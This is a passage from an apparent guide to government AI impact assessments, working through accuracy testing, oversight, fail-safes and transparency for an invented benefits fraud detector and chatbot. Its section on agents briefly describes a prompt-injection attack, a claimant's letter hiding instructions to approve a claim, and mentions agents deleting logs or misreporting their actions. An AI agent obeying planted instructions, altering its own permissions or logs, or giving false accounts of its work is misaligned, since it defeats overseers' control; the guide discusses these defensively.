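Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, and no single threshold could suit both a system that scores fraud risk and one that marks exams. A lax developer could therefore pick a threshold it knows the system will pass. But the developer must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, along with known circumstances that could affect them and, when appropriate, the results for particular groups. A deployer can compare those figures with the results of its own tests.

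### Acceptance criteria

The Digital Transformation Agency describes acceptance criteria as specific, objective and verifiable conditions under which a potential harm is adequately controlled. "The system is 95% accurate" does not meet that description, because it is not connected to any harm. For the fraud flags, the benefits agency might adopt these criteria, with figures invented for the example:

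- At least half of the claims the system flags turn out to be fraudulent.
- The system finds at least 65% of the fraudulent claims in a random sample from the past year.
- It attaches fewer than 1% of its scores to the wrong person's file.
- The limit on wrong files also holds for claimants who have changed their name, who are the likeliest victims of a mix-up.

The first criterion protects honest claimants, and the second protects the agency from paying for a system that finds little. Both are needed, since a system could meet the first by flagging only the two or three most blatant cases a year. Officials should also record why they chose each figure, so that a reviewer can tell a carefully chosen limit from one the vendor suggested.

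### How many of the flags will be wrong

Suppose the company reports that its detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of honest claims that it leaves alone. Both figures sound high. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, 10,000 claims would produce these results:

1. There are 200 fraudulent claims, and the detector flags 95% of them, which is 190.
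2. There are 9,800 honest claims, and it wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 490.
3. It flags 680 claims in all, and 490 of those, or 72%, are honest.

The general formula is:

wrong share of flags = (1 − specificity) × (1 − fraud rate) ÷ [(1 − specificity) × (1 − fraud rate) + sensitivity × fraud rate]

The fraud rate, or base rate, matters so much because honest claims vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, and a small percentage of the honest claims can be more than a large percentage of the fraudulent ones. If the company tested its detector on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, as is common, only 5% of the flags would have been wrong. The company could truthfully report that figure, but it would not tell the agency what share of flags would be wrong in actual use.

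The result also changes if the estimated fraud rate is off. Based on the random sample described earlier, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 2.6%. The share of flags that are wrong would be 79% at the lowest rate and 66% at the highest, and the detector would fail the first criterion in both cases.

If investigators now choose claims at random, the detector would still raise the number of frauds they find in every 100 investigations from two to 28. It therefore looks excellent on the comparison with existing practice that the American memorandum requires. An agency could reasonably accept fewer than one correct flag in two if a flag leads only to a second look at the file, but not if it stops payments.

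The agency can also change the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. Suppose a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 99%. Out of 10,000 claims, the detector would now flag 140 fraudulent ones and 98 honest ones, so 41% of its flags would be wrong. It would pass the first two criteria but miss 60 frauds instead of 10. Because the same model can produce such different results at different thresholds, a test report that omits the threshold gives little indication of how the system will perform.

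### How many tests are enough

The third criterion concerns a rare error, a score on the wrong person's file. If the agency checks 100 files and finds no mix-ups, the error rate could still be nearly 3%. At 100,000 claims a year, about 3,000 people would have someone else's score.

The reasoning takes a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be the true error rate and *n* the number of tests.

1. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − *p*.
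2. If the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. To get a limit at 95% confidence, find the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Take natural logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
5. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact limits, from step 3, are:

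| Tests, all without error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show an error rate below 1%, the agency needs 299 tests without an error. If one test finds an error, it needs 473 in total to support the same claim. The agency should decide on the number beforehand, because a team that keeps adding tests until the results look right gives itself extra chances to pass.

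The limit for a subgroup depends on its number of tests. If 50 of the 300 files belong to people who have changed their name, and the system handled all 50 correctly, its error rate for them could still be nearly 6%. The agency would then have met the third criterion but not the fourth. It can fix this by testing another 250 such files. It should then report that group's results separately, because the enlarged sample no longer resembles the whole caseload.

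A large test sample can also contain too few fraudulent claims. A random sample of 300 claims will contain about six. If the detector catches all six, the agency still cannot rule out that it misses 39% of fraud, which is too weak a result to meet the second criterion. Finding 300 fraudulent claims by random sampling would take about 15,000 investigations. Agencies can add known frauds from past cases instead, but the test then measures how well the detector catches the kinds of fraud that investigators already know how to find.

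The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble live cases. A hundred variations on the same ten files are closer to ten tests than to a hundred. 95% confidence means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, a run this clean would turn up at most one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below the limit.

When errors are common, the agency needs a margin around the measured rate. If 90 of 200 flags are wrong, the measured rate is 45% and its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 51%. The measured rate meets the first criterion but the upper limit does not, so the agency has not yet shown that at least half of the flags are right. With 360 wrong flags out of 800, the measured rate is the same, but the upper limit drops to 48%. A well-written criterion therefore specifies whether the measured rate or its upper limit has to pass.

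### Testing the version that people will use

A test result applies to the configuration that was tested. For a fraud score, the configuration includes the model version, the threshold and the data feed. For a chatbot, it also includes the operator's written instructions, any filters on the answers and any connection to a search engine. If any of these changes, the old results may no longer apply.

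Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarised a test of seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked each product in the same words. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate on voting questions was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

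NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) includes a response from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is methodologically sound. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) lists directing people to accurate voting information among the company's election measures, and a test that bypassed such a measure would not show what ordinary users see. But if the web results really were comparable, missing safeguards probably do not explain most of the errors. The best evidence would come from running the same questions through both interfaces on the same days, with graders who did not know which interface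 produced each answer.

The web result is more relevant to a voter who opens the website, while the developer interface result is more relevant to a county office that builds its own voter helpline on that interface, because the office may have to supply safeguards that the website already has.

*AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), a Los Angeles Times opinion article from an earlier test, noted that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Experts in that test, including election officials, rated half of the answers from five models inaccurate. Those models are long out of date, but the caution about interfaces still applies.

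The test report should therefore state which version, settings, instructions and interface were tested, and when. Developers can also update a hosted model without the agency doing anything, and the agency will then be using a system it has not tested.

### Systems that write text

Suppose the benefits agency also wants a chatbot that answers claimants' questions about housing support. The principles above still hold, but errors are harder to define and count. Once someone has investigated a fraud flag, the agency knows whether it was right. A chatbot's answer can be accurate but incomplete, or wrong in a way that hardly matters, and the same question can get a different answer an hour later.

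Testing can begin with a reference set, a list of questions with answers that experts have checked. For each question, the experts record the facts a good answer must contain, the mistakes that would make it unacceptable, and the date they last checked the rules. For example, a good answer to "Do I have to tell you if my son moves out?" might need to include a yes and the correct deadline, and any answer that amounts to "no" would fail. The agency should withhold part of the set from the supplier so that nobody can tune the chatbot to it.

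Test questions should come from real enquiries where possible. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested chatbots on election questions drawn from autocomplete suggestions, then checked the facts and coded the responses. Such suggestions resemble what real people type into a search box, but people tend to write more to a chatbot. A benefits agency has call records and emails, which are better sources. It also needs difficult questions, but it should report those separately. The election study collected 400 responses per model and covered ten states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. That is a good way to find weaknesses, but the error rate in those states may well be higher than in the country as a whole.

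Repeated runs can catch errors that a single run misses. If a chatbot gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and five runs will still miss it 59% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer takes 29 runs, close to the 30 given by the rule of three (3 divided by 0.1). Few agencies can run every question 29 times, so they should save the long series for questions where a wrong answer would leave someone unable to pay their rent.

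The agency learns less about the overall error rate from repeating questions than from adding new ones, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose it asks 200 questions five times each, which gives 1,000 answers. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per question and *r* is the correlation between runs. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information about the overall error rate as 333 independent ones.

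How graders define an error can change the result by more than the choice of sample. In the October voting test, 13.9% of logistics answers contained something outdated or inaccurate, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline. Both figures are legitimate, but a developer will prefer the second and a critic the first, so an acceptance criterion has to specify which one it limits.

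Minor errors may be worth counting too. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) treats the accumulation of small mistakes as a greater concern than any single falsehood, because it could frustrate people until they gave up on voting. Someone who gets three slightly different explanations of a housing form could give up in the same way. Measuring accuracy alone would not catch this problem. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to voters' questions even as their accuracy improved.

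At least two people should grade a sample of the answers independently, without knowing which system or version wrote them. Their rate of agreement can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two graders agree on 90% of answers and each marks 10% as wrong. If each had picked that 10% at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Graders with a score like that probably need a clearer definition of "wrong" before anyone relies on the error rate they report. An agency can use another AI model to grade more answers, but it should first check that model's grades against the human ones.

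Testers need to count refusals separately from errors, because a chatbot that declined every question would have an error rate of zero but be useless. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish-language voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Measuring only the accuracy of completed answers would have missed that gap. The benefits agency could set limits on both the share of harmful answers and the share of reasonable questions that go unanswered, and check each language separately.

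### Whether there has been a pilot

A pilot can show what investigators will do with the flags and how the system performs when the payroll data arrives late, which tests on past claims cannot. Under question 6.5, officials planning a pilot describe its scope and length, its objectives and performance measures, how they will choose participants and obtain consent, and how they will limit the risks. If they have already run one, the Digital Transformation Agency asks how the outcome compared with their expectations and what they changed as a result.

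Officials who do not plan a pilot have to explain why and describe how else they will check performance and gather feedback. Saying that another agency already uses the product is a weak explanation unless that agency has similar claims and will share its results. A better explanation might be that the system handles only 40 cases a year, so a pilot would take years to produce useful results, and that staff will check every output instead.

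The acceptance criteria should determine the size of a pilot. With the higher threshold, the fraud detector flags about 238 claims in every 10,000. An office that handles 500 claims a month would get about 12 flags a month and need about 17 months to collect 200, which was still too few to pass in the earlier example. A region with 3,000 claims a month would collect 200 flags in about three months and 800 in about eleven. Many pilots last three months because that suits the budget, and they leave a favourable impression but too little data to judge the system against the criteria.

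A cautious agency could start with a silent trial, in which the system scores live claims but nobody acts on the scores. Staff investigate a random sample of claims in the usual way and compare their findings with the scores afterwards. No claimant loses money because of a wrong flag, although the agency still processes their data and needs legal authority to do so. A silent trial cannot show how investigators respond to a flag, so a small live pilot should follow.

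Letting people opt in or out, as the American memorandum prefers, is fair to them and works well for a chatbot. For fraud detection, it could make the evidence unreliable, because people who are committing fraud are unlikely to volunteer. The fraud rate among participants would fall, so a larger share of flags would be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. The silent trial avoids most of this problem because it doesn't affect anyone's payments.

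The American exemption for certified pilots creates another problem, because the practices it relaxes include pre-deployment testing. A pilot could therefore use an untested system on real claimants. The EU is stricter. Developers can include real-world trials in their testing, but the AI Act's exclusion for research and development does not cover those trials. The benefits agency would do better to treat the pilot as the last stage of testing and begin it only after the system has passed tests on past claims.

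The pilot may also show that a criterion was unrealistic or that a different threshold would work better. The agency can change either if it records the reason. But if officials use the pilot's claims to tune the threshold, they need new claims to show that the change worked.

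## Questions about safety: harms, human oversight and stopping the system

A system that passes all its tests will still make mistakes. With the higher threshold, the fraud detector in the benefits example wrongly flags 98 of every 10,000 claims, or 980 of the 100,000 the agency handles each year. The safety questions in an assessment cover what happens to the people who filed those claims, how soon anyone notices the mistakes, and who can stop the system.

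### A short hazard analysis

A hazard analysis starts from a failure and follows it to the harm. For each way the fraud detector could fail, officials write down who gets hurt, how soon someone would notice, which safeguard would act, and what risk would remain. The benefits agency's analysis might begin like this:

| Failure | Who is hurt | How soon someone notices | Safeguard that acts | Remaining risk |
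|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags an honest claim | A household whose payment the agency suspends, and its landlord | The claimant within days; the agency perhaps not until the investigation ends | A caseworker checks the file before any suspension | The caseworker agrees with the wrong flag |
| Payroll data arrives a month late | Hundreds of claimants whose income no longer seems to match | The same day if software counts the flags; otherwise when complaints come in | Software holds all flags when the daily count is double the usual | A smaller data fault that stays under the limit |
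| A score lands on the wrong person's file | Often someone who has changed their name | Possibly never | An identity check before staff open the file | Two people whose details match on every field |
| The model misses a new kind of fraud | Taxpayers | Only when staff investigate claims that the model did not flag | Random investigations | Fraud too rare for the sample to catch |
| The company's service goes down | Few people at first | At once | Staff choose claims at random | Staff find less fraud until the service returns |

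The column on noticing is often the hardest to fill in honestly. A UK government team wrote Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* after building its own writing assistant. The toolkit calls this kind of exercise a "pre-mortem", and one of its prompts is whether staff could spot a harm instantly or only after the tool had been in use for a long time. The longer a harm goes unnoticed, the more people it can affect.

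Canada's questionnaire also scores how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Officials should answer from the claimant's position, because an agency that can restore a payment in minutes still cannot undo an eviction caused by the missed payments. If a landlord can start eviction proceedings after two months of arrears, an appeal that takes ten weeks comes too late to prevent them.

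The analysis also helps officials choose between safeguards. For the 980 wrong flags a year, the agency might consider these options:

- Suspend payment as soon as the flag appears. All 980 honest claims go unpaid for a time.
- Have a caseworker check each flag first. If caseworkers recognise 70% of the wrong flags, 294 honest claims still go unpaid. If they recognise only 30%, the figure is 686.
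- Keep paying until an investigator finds evidence of fraud. Hardly any honest claimant loses money because of a flag, however well the caseworkers perform, but the agency also pays up to 1,400 fraudulent claims for longer.

The last option costs money, but it does not depend on anyone staying alert. Article 9 of the EU AI Act puts safeguards in a similar order. Developers of high-risk systems must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and overall.

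Article 9 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which might include an investigator treating a fraud score as proof of fraud. But the benefits agency, not the developer, decides whether to suspend payments, so the agency still needs its own analysis.

### What the tools require

The main tools all cover human oversight, but they put the duty on different people and describe it in different detail.

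| Tool | Human involvement | Operator training | Stopping the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, questions 6.7 and 6.8 | Staff and affected people can raise concerns; the design discourages over-reliance | Initial and continuing, including when to override the system | The agency is ready to disengage it quickly and safely |
| United States, M-25-21 | Oversight suited to high-impact uses; timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Periodic, and specific to the system | A fail-safe, when practicable; use that does not comply must stop |
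| Canada, Levels III and IV | A human makes the final decision, with specific points for intervention before it | Courses that staff must complete | Recovery and continuity plans in case the system is unavailable |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | A stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state |

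The Digital Transformation Agency's baseline for operators closely resembles the list in Article 14. Operators should understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, know that people tend to over-rely on AI, interpret the outputs correctly, and be able to decide when to disregard, override or reverse them. In the EU, the developer must build the system so that operators can do this, and a separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. In Australia, the whole task falls to the agency using the system, which may have bought a product with no override function. Officials should therefore find out before signing a contract what controls they would have if the system malfunctioned, as the procurement guidance suggests.

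The US Office of Management and Budget weakens its rule on fail-safes by requiring one only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". Its example of an exception is a safety mechanism that has to act immediately, where waiting for human approval could defeat the purpose. That exception is sensible, but the reference to existing practices is harder to defend, because an agency that has never had fail-safes could cite its existing practices as a reason not to introduce them.

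Canada has the clearest rule, and it may apply to more cases than a department expects. The Government of Canada counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, so on a plain reading, an official would have to decide whether a Level III fraud flag leads to an investigation.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive does not describe what that official must do, though, so someone who confirmed 200 flags an hour would arguably satisfy it. The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft is better on this point. At Levels III and IV, humans would review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would also record human overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use these records to find and correct problems. None of the four tools specifies how many of the system's errors reviewers must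 catch.

### Whether a human reviewer makes the system safe

There are good reasons to doubt that having a human make the final decision is a sufficient safeguard, though officials often give this answer to the safety questions. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), applies her argument to decisions about people and collects evidence from experiments and real systems.

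Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category presented as coming from an AI system. They deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, and a second opinion mattered most, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

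Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on machine recommendations. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some with machine recommendations. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Other research found that simple explanations reduced over-reliance when tasks were difficult. The effect probably depends on the task and the explanation, so an agency should test its explanations on its own staff.

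The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were based on 528 members of the public who had completed a timed adding task and a game in which they could keep or return borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well at the adding or returned more of the money.

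The researchers divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 chose without any AI.
- 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both, and that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

The professionals knew which model they had, and the researchers warned those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as often as the others followed the fair model. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led professionals to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

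Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to rely on algorithms rather than excessive trust in them. The bias still influenced the professionals' choices, so frequent disagreement with a model is not evidence that reviewers are catching the right errors.

When it announced the study in January, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right, though the experiment paid overseers for their applicants' performance and not for fairness, and most would have earned more by following either model completely. An employer could reward different behaviour. But in follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness,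 so the experiment's incentives may have been fairly realistic.

Two government cases support this. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review while working to targets that rewarded volume. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. The advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. More attentive reviewers would not have solved either problem, because the organisations had made careful review difficult.

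### How to measure oversight

An agency can design and test human oversight as it would any other safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. An agency can check the first three fairly directly, but the fourth depends partly on what managers reward.

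How often reviewers agree with a system is easy to measure but shows little. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that the system was nearly always right or that officers rarely questioned it.

The fraud detector shows why agreement is a poor measure. It flags 238 of 10,000 claims, and 140 of those are fraudulent and 98 are honest. Suppose two offices each review all 238 and overrule the detector on 48, so each agrees with it about 80% of the time.

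| | Careful office | Office that overrules at random |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims it clears | 48 | 20 |
| Fraudulent claims it wrongly clears | 0 | 28 |
| Honest claims still under suspicion | 50 | 78 |
| Share of wrong flags caught | 49% | 20% |

To tell these offices apart, the agency has to measure the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch and the share of correct flags that they clear. It can measure these only on cases where it already knows the correct answer.

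Airport security does this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-ray queue at unpredictable moments and tells screeners straight away whether they caught them. The benefits agency could also put closed cases into the caseworkers' queue, with a safeguard so that a test file can never stop a real payment. It would need a fair number of test cases to estimate the catch rate precisely. If caseworkers catch 24 of 30 planted wrong flags, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 92%.

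The agency should also look at each reviewer's results, because an average can hide the reviewers whose methods are worth copying. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better.

Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's may help. This is awkward with fraud flags, because the flag is why the caseworker has the file. The agency could get around that by mixing in randomly chosen claims without marking which ones were flagged.

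Another option is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 30% of wrong flags and they work independently, both will miss only 9%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and tends to follow it, the figure could be close to 30% again. Even reviewers who work separately may be misled by the same odd payslip, so the share they both miss will probably be somewhere between 9% and 30%.

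Small details of the checking task can also affect how well people catch an AI system's errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. When participants had to correct the errors they reported, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. In the benefits office, a caseworker who must write a page to clear a claimant but only click once to confirm a flag is similarly tempted to accept wrong flags. Requiring a short reason for either choice would be fairer.

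It is easier to check whether caseworkers have enough time to review the flagged claims. At 100,000 claims a year, the detector flags 2,380. If a proper review takes 45 minutes, the agency needs about 1,785 hours a year, or slightly more than one full-time post. If the project's budget allows only 200 hours, caseworkers have about five minutes per file. The assessment should not describe that as a meaningful review.

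There is less evidence that these measures work than that unaided oversight fails. An agency should therefore treat its chosen design as something to test in the pilot. A useful assessment would ask:

- What can the reviewer find out that the model did not already take into account?
- How long does a proper review take, and has the agency paid for the hours?
- Can a reviewer overrule the system without a manager's permission?
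- What share of wrong flags do reviewers catch in planted tests, and what share of correct flags do they clear?
- At what rates would the agency change the process or stop using the system?

### Fail-safes, off switches and fallback services

Some failures produce errors faster than people can review them case by case. If late payroll data produces 900 flags overnight, the agency needs to stop all of them. A fail-safe does this automatically, for instance by holding the flags when the daily count passes a limit. An off switch lets a person stop them, and a fallback service keeps the work going while the system is stopped.

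The Australian form has space to name the person who can stop the system in normal operation and the person who can disengage it immediately to prevent harm. The Digital Transformation Agency's examples of when to disengage are a data breach, unauthorised access and a compromised system. Officials should add ordinary failures, since a surge of wrong flags can hurt claimants even when nobody has attacked the system.

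They also need to decide what stopping the system involves. Article 14 of the AI Act refers to a halt in a safe state, which for a machine tool usually means that it stops moving. In housing support, stopping payments is what causes the harm. Switching off the detector prevents new flags, but any payment that staff have already suspended because of it stays suspended. A proper stop would also mean restoring those payments, withdrawing every flag raised since the fault began, and telling the investigators who are working on those flags.

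When the company hosts the system, the agency should check that it can cut the connection without the company's help, including outside working hours. The simplest way to check is to rehearse the disconnection and time it. A rehearsal may show, for example, that only one person has the password and that person is on leave.

Officials may keep a faulty system running if they have nothing to replace it. Suppose the benefits agency's chatbot answers 600 enquiries a day and the remaining phone staff can handle 200. Switching off the chatbot would leave 400 enquiries a day unanswered. Government Communications also suggests considering whether staff could lose skills that the organisation still needs. Investigators who have worked only from flags for three years may no longer be good at choosing cases themselves, which is another reason to keep some random investigations.

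### Questions for agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its detector with an agent that reads a claim, looks up payroll records, writes to the claimant and can suspend the payment. Unlike the detector, the agent can act on a wrong score before anyone opens the file.

Errors are also more likely in longer tasks. If each step goes right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task is error-free only 82% of the time. The agent may correct some of its errors, but one misread payslip early on can affect every later step.

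Asking a human to approve each step would not solve this. With 2,380 cases a year and 20 steps in each, staff would face 47,600 requests a year and would probably start approving them without reading. The agency would do better to sort the agent's actions by whether it could undo them, and to set the agent's permissions accordingly.

| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Sensible permission |
|---|---|---|
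| Read a claim and its payroll record | There is nothing to undo, though a privacy breach is possible | The agent acts alone, with access to that claim only |
| Draft a letter | Yes | The agent acts alone |
| Send the letter | No | An official approves it first |
| Suspend a payment | In the software, yes; for a family that has missed its rent, perhaps not | An official decides and does it |
| Change its own permissions or delete its logs | Not reliably | The software blocks it |

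The software that the agent operates should enforce these limits. A written instruction not to suspend payments is a weaker safeguard than an account that cannot suspend them, because the agent may misapply the instruction or come across a conflicting one. For example, a claimant could upload a letter with hidden instructions to approve the claim, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent with few permissions can do less damage if the attack works.

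The agency might limit the agent's scope by capping it at 50 claims an hour, allowing it to contact only the payroll and letter systems, and making it stop after three failed attempts at the same step. A fault would then affect dozens of people instead of thousands before someone noticed.

The action log should record each instruction, each record the agent opened, each change it made and who approved it. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The agent's summary of its actions is no substitute, since it can be wrong. Officials also need the log to work out which actions to reverse when they stop the agent. Stopping the agent means closing the program, withdrawing its access to other systems and cancelling any tasks it has scheduled.

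Government assessment forms mostly cover these matters through general questions. The Australian form has no section on agents, but officials could describe an agent's permissions and how to shut it down under the questions on responsibilities and disengagement. The Office of Management and Budget's definition of AI explicitly includes fully autonomous systems. Its monitoring rules encourage traceability where possible, but its minimum practices do not mention an agent's permissions. Canada's questionnaire scores whether a decision is reversible, which is less precise than assessing each action an agent can take.

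Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is more specific. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and defining checkpoints at which a human must approve the agent's actions. The framework is voluntary, but an agency in another country could add its questions to a national form without waiting for the form's next revision.

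## Questions about transparency: notice, explanation and publication

The transparency questions in an assessment cover three duties. A benefits agency that uses AI to detect fraud, for example, has to tell claimants that it does so, explain each decision to the person it concerns, and publish information about the system for the public. Doing one well does not make up for neglecting another. A thorough web page about the fraud detector will not help a claimant who does not know that software flagged their claim.

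| Tool | Telling people that AI is in use | Explaining a decision | Publishing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, questions 8.2 to 8.5 and 9.1 | Notice when AI materially influences an action with a legal or significant effect; disclosure when people deal with AI directly | Officials should be able to explain how AI made or informed a decision | Details of the use case "where appropriate"; a general statement for the whole agency is compulsory |
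| Canada, Appendix C (November 2024 draft) | Plain-language notice at every level | A general explanation at every level; an individual one for refusals from Level II up | Assessment results before launch, and the expert review or a summary of it from Level II up |
| United States, M-25-21 | Not among the minimum practices | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; no separate duty to explain | A yearly inventory of uses |
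| EU AI Act | Article 50 for chatbots and similar systems; Article 26 for people subject to high-risk decisions | Article 86, on request | Public bodies register high-risk uses in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public |

### Telling people that AI is in use

Under question 9.1, the Digital Transformation Agency wants officials to notify people when AI has materially influenced an administrative action that has a legal or significant effect on them. Material influence includes recommending a decision to a human, and the effects include those on housing and benefits granted by law. The benefits agency would therefore need to notify any claimant whose payment it suspended after an AI flag, even if a caseworker approved the suspension. The notice should also explain how to challenge the action.

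It is less certain whether the agency must tell claimants about a flag if investigators then clear them. If their payments continue, the flag has arguably had no legal or significant effect, so the agency might never tell them. This does little harm to most of them, but someone with an unusual payslip could be investigated every year without learning why.

Canadian departments must give notice before the decision, through every channel they use to deliver the service. The Government of Canada's directive covers, among other activities, estimating the probability of fraud in a financial transaction. The government's November 2024 draft removes the exception for Level I systems.

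A notice can meet any of these rules and still be useless. "We may use automated tools to improve our services" is so vague that it could describe a spelling checker. A better sentence for the claim form would be "We use software to choose which claims to check for fraud, and an officer decides what happens next." The agency should repeat this in any letter about a flagged claim, because few people remember a form they filled in months earlier.

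Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This covers the agency's chatbot but not its fraud detector, which doesn't interact with claimants. The detector falls under Article 26, which applies from 2 December 2027 and requires deployers of listed high-risk systems to tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

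American claimants are in a weaker position. Under the Biden administration's earlier memorandum, agencies had to notify people whom AI had negatively affected, but notice is not among the minimum practices in M-25-21. M-25-21 does require appeals, for which agencies can adapt their existing process. A claimant who doesn't know about the score can still appeal the refusal, but is unlikely to argue that the software confused two files.

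Question 8.4 of Australia's impact assessment covers disclosure to people who use an AI system or see its output, including the agency's own staff. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests written or spoken statements, machine-readable labels, and stylistic signals such as an obviously synthetic voice, which it recommends combining with other methods. It accepts that a low-risk system may not need a non-AI alternative, but a housing chatbot seems to need one, since a claimant who cannot get a clear answer about a deadline may lose money.

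### A model explanation for one refused claim

Canada has the most detailed list of what an explanation should contain. The letter below, to an invented claimant, covers the items that the Government of Canada's November 2024 draft lists for individual refusals. It also includes several items from the draft's list for published general explanations.

| Item | Text of the letter | Who has the information |
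|---|---|---|
| Reason for the decision | "We have refused your claim for housing support. Your payslips show a household income of $1,980 a month. The limit for two people is $1,800." | The agency |
| Role of the system | "We use software to choose which claims to check. It picked out yours, but it did not decide your claim." | The agency |
| Data | "The software compared your form with payroll records and your address history." | The agency knows what it sends; **the developer** has to confirm what the model uses |
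| Output and its meaning | "It scores each claim for possible fraud. About four in ten of the claims it picks out are honest. This letter is not a finding of fraud." | The agency, from its own tests |
| Principal factors | "Two things raised your score: the gap between your declared income and the payroll records, and your recent change of address. The first counted for about twice as much." | **The developer** |
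| How staff used the output | "An officer read your file, asked you for payslips, and decided your claim on the basis of those payslips." | The agency |
| Recourse | "You can ask for a review by 30 June. An officer who has not seen the score will look at your claim again." | The agency |
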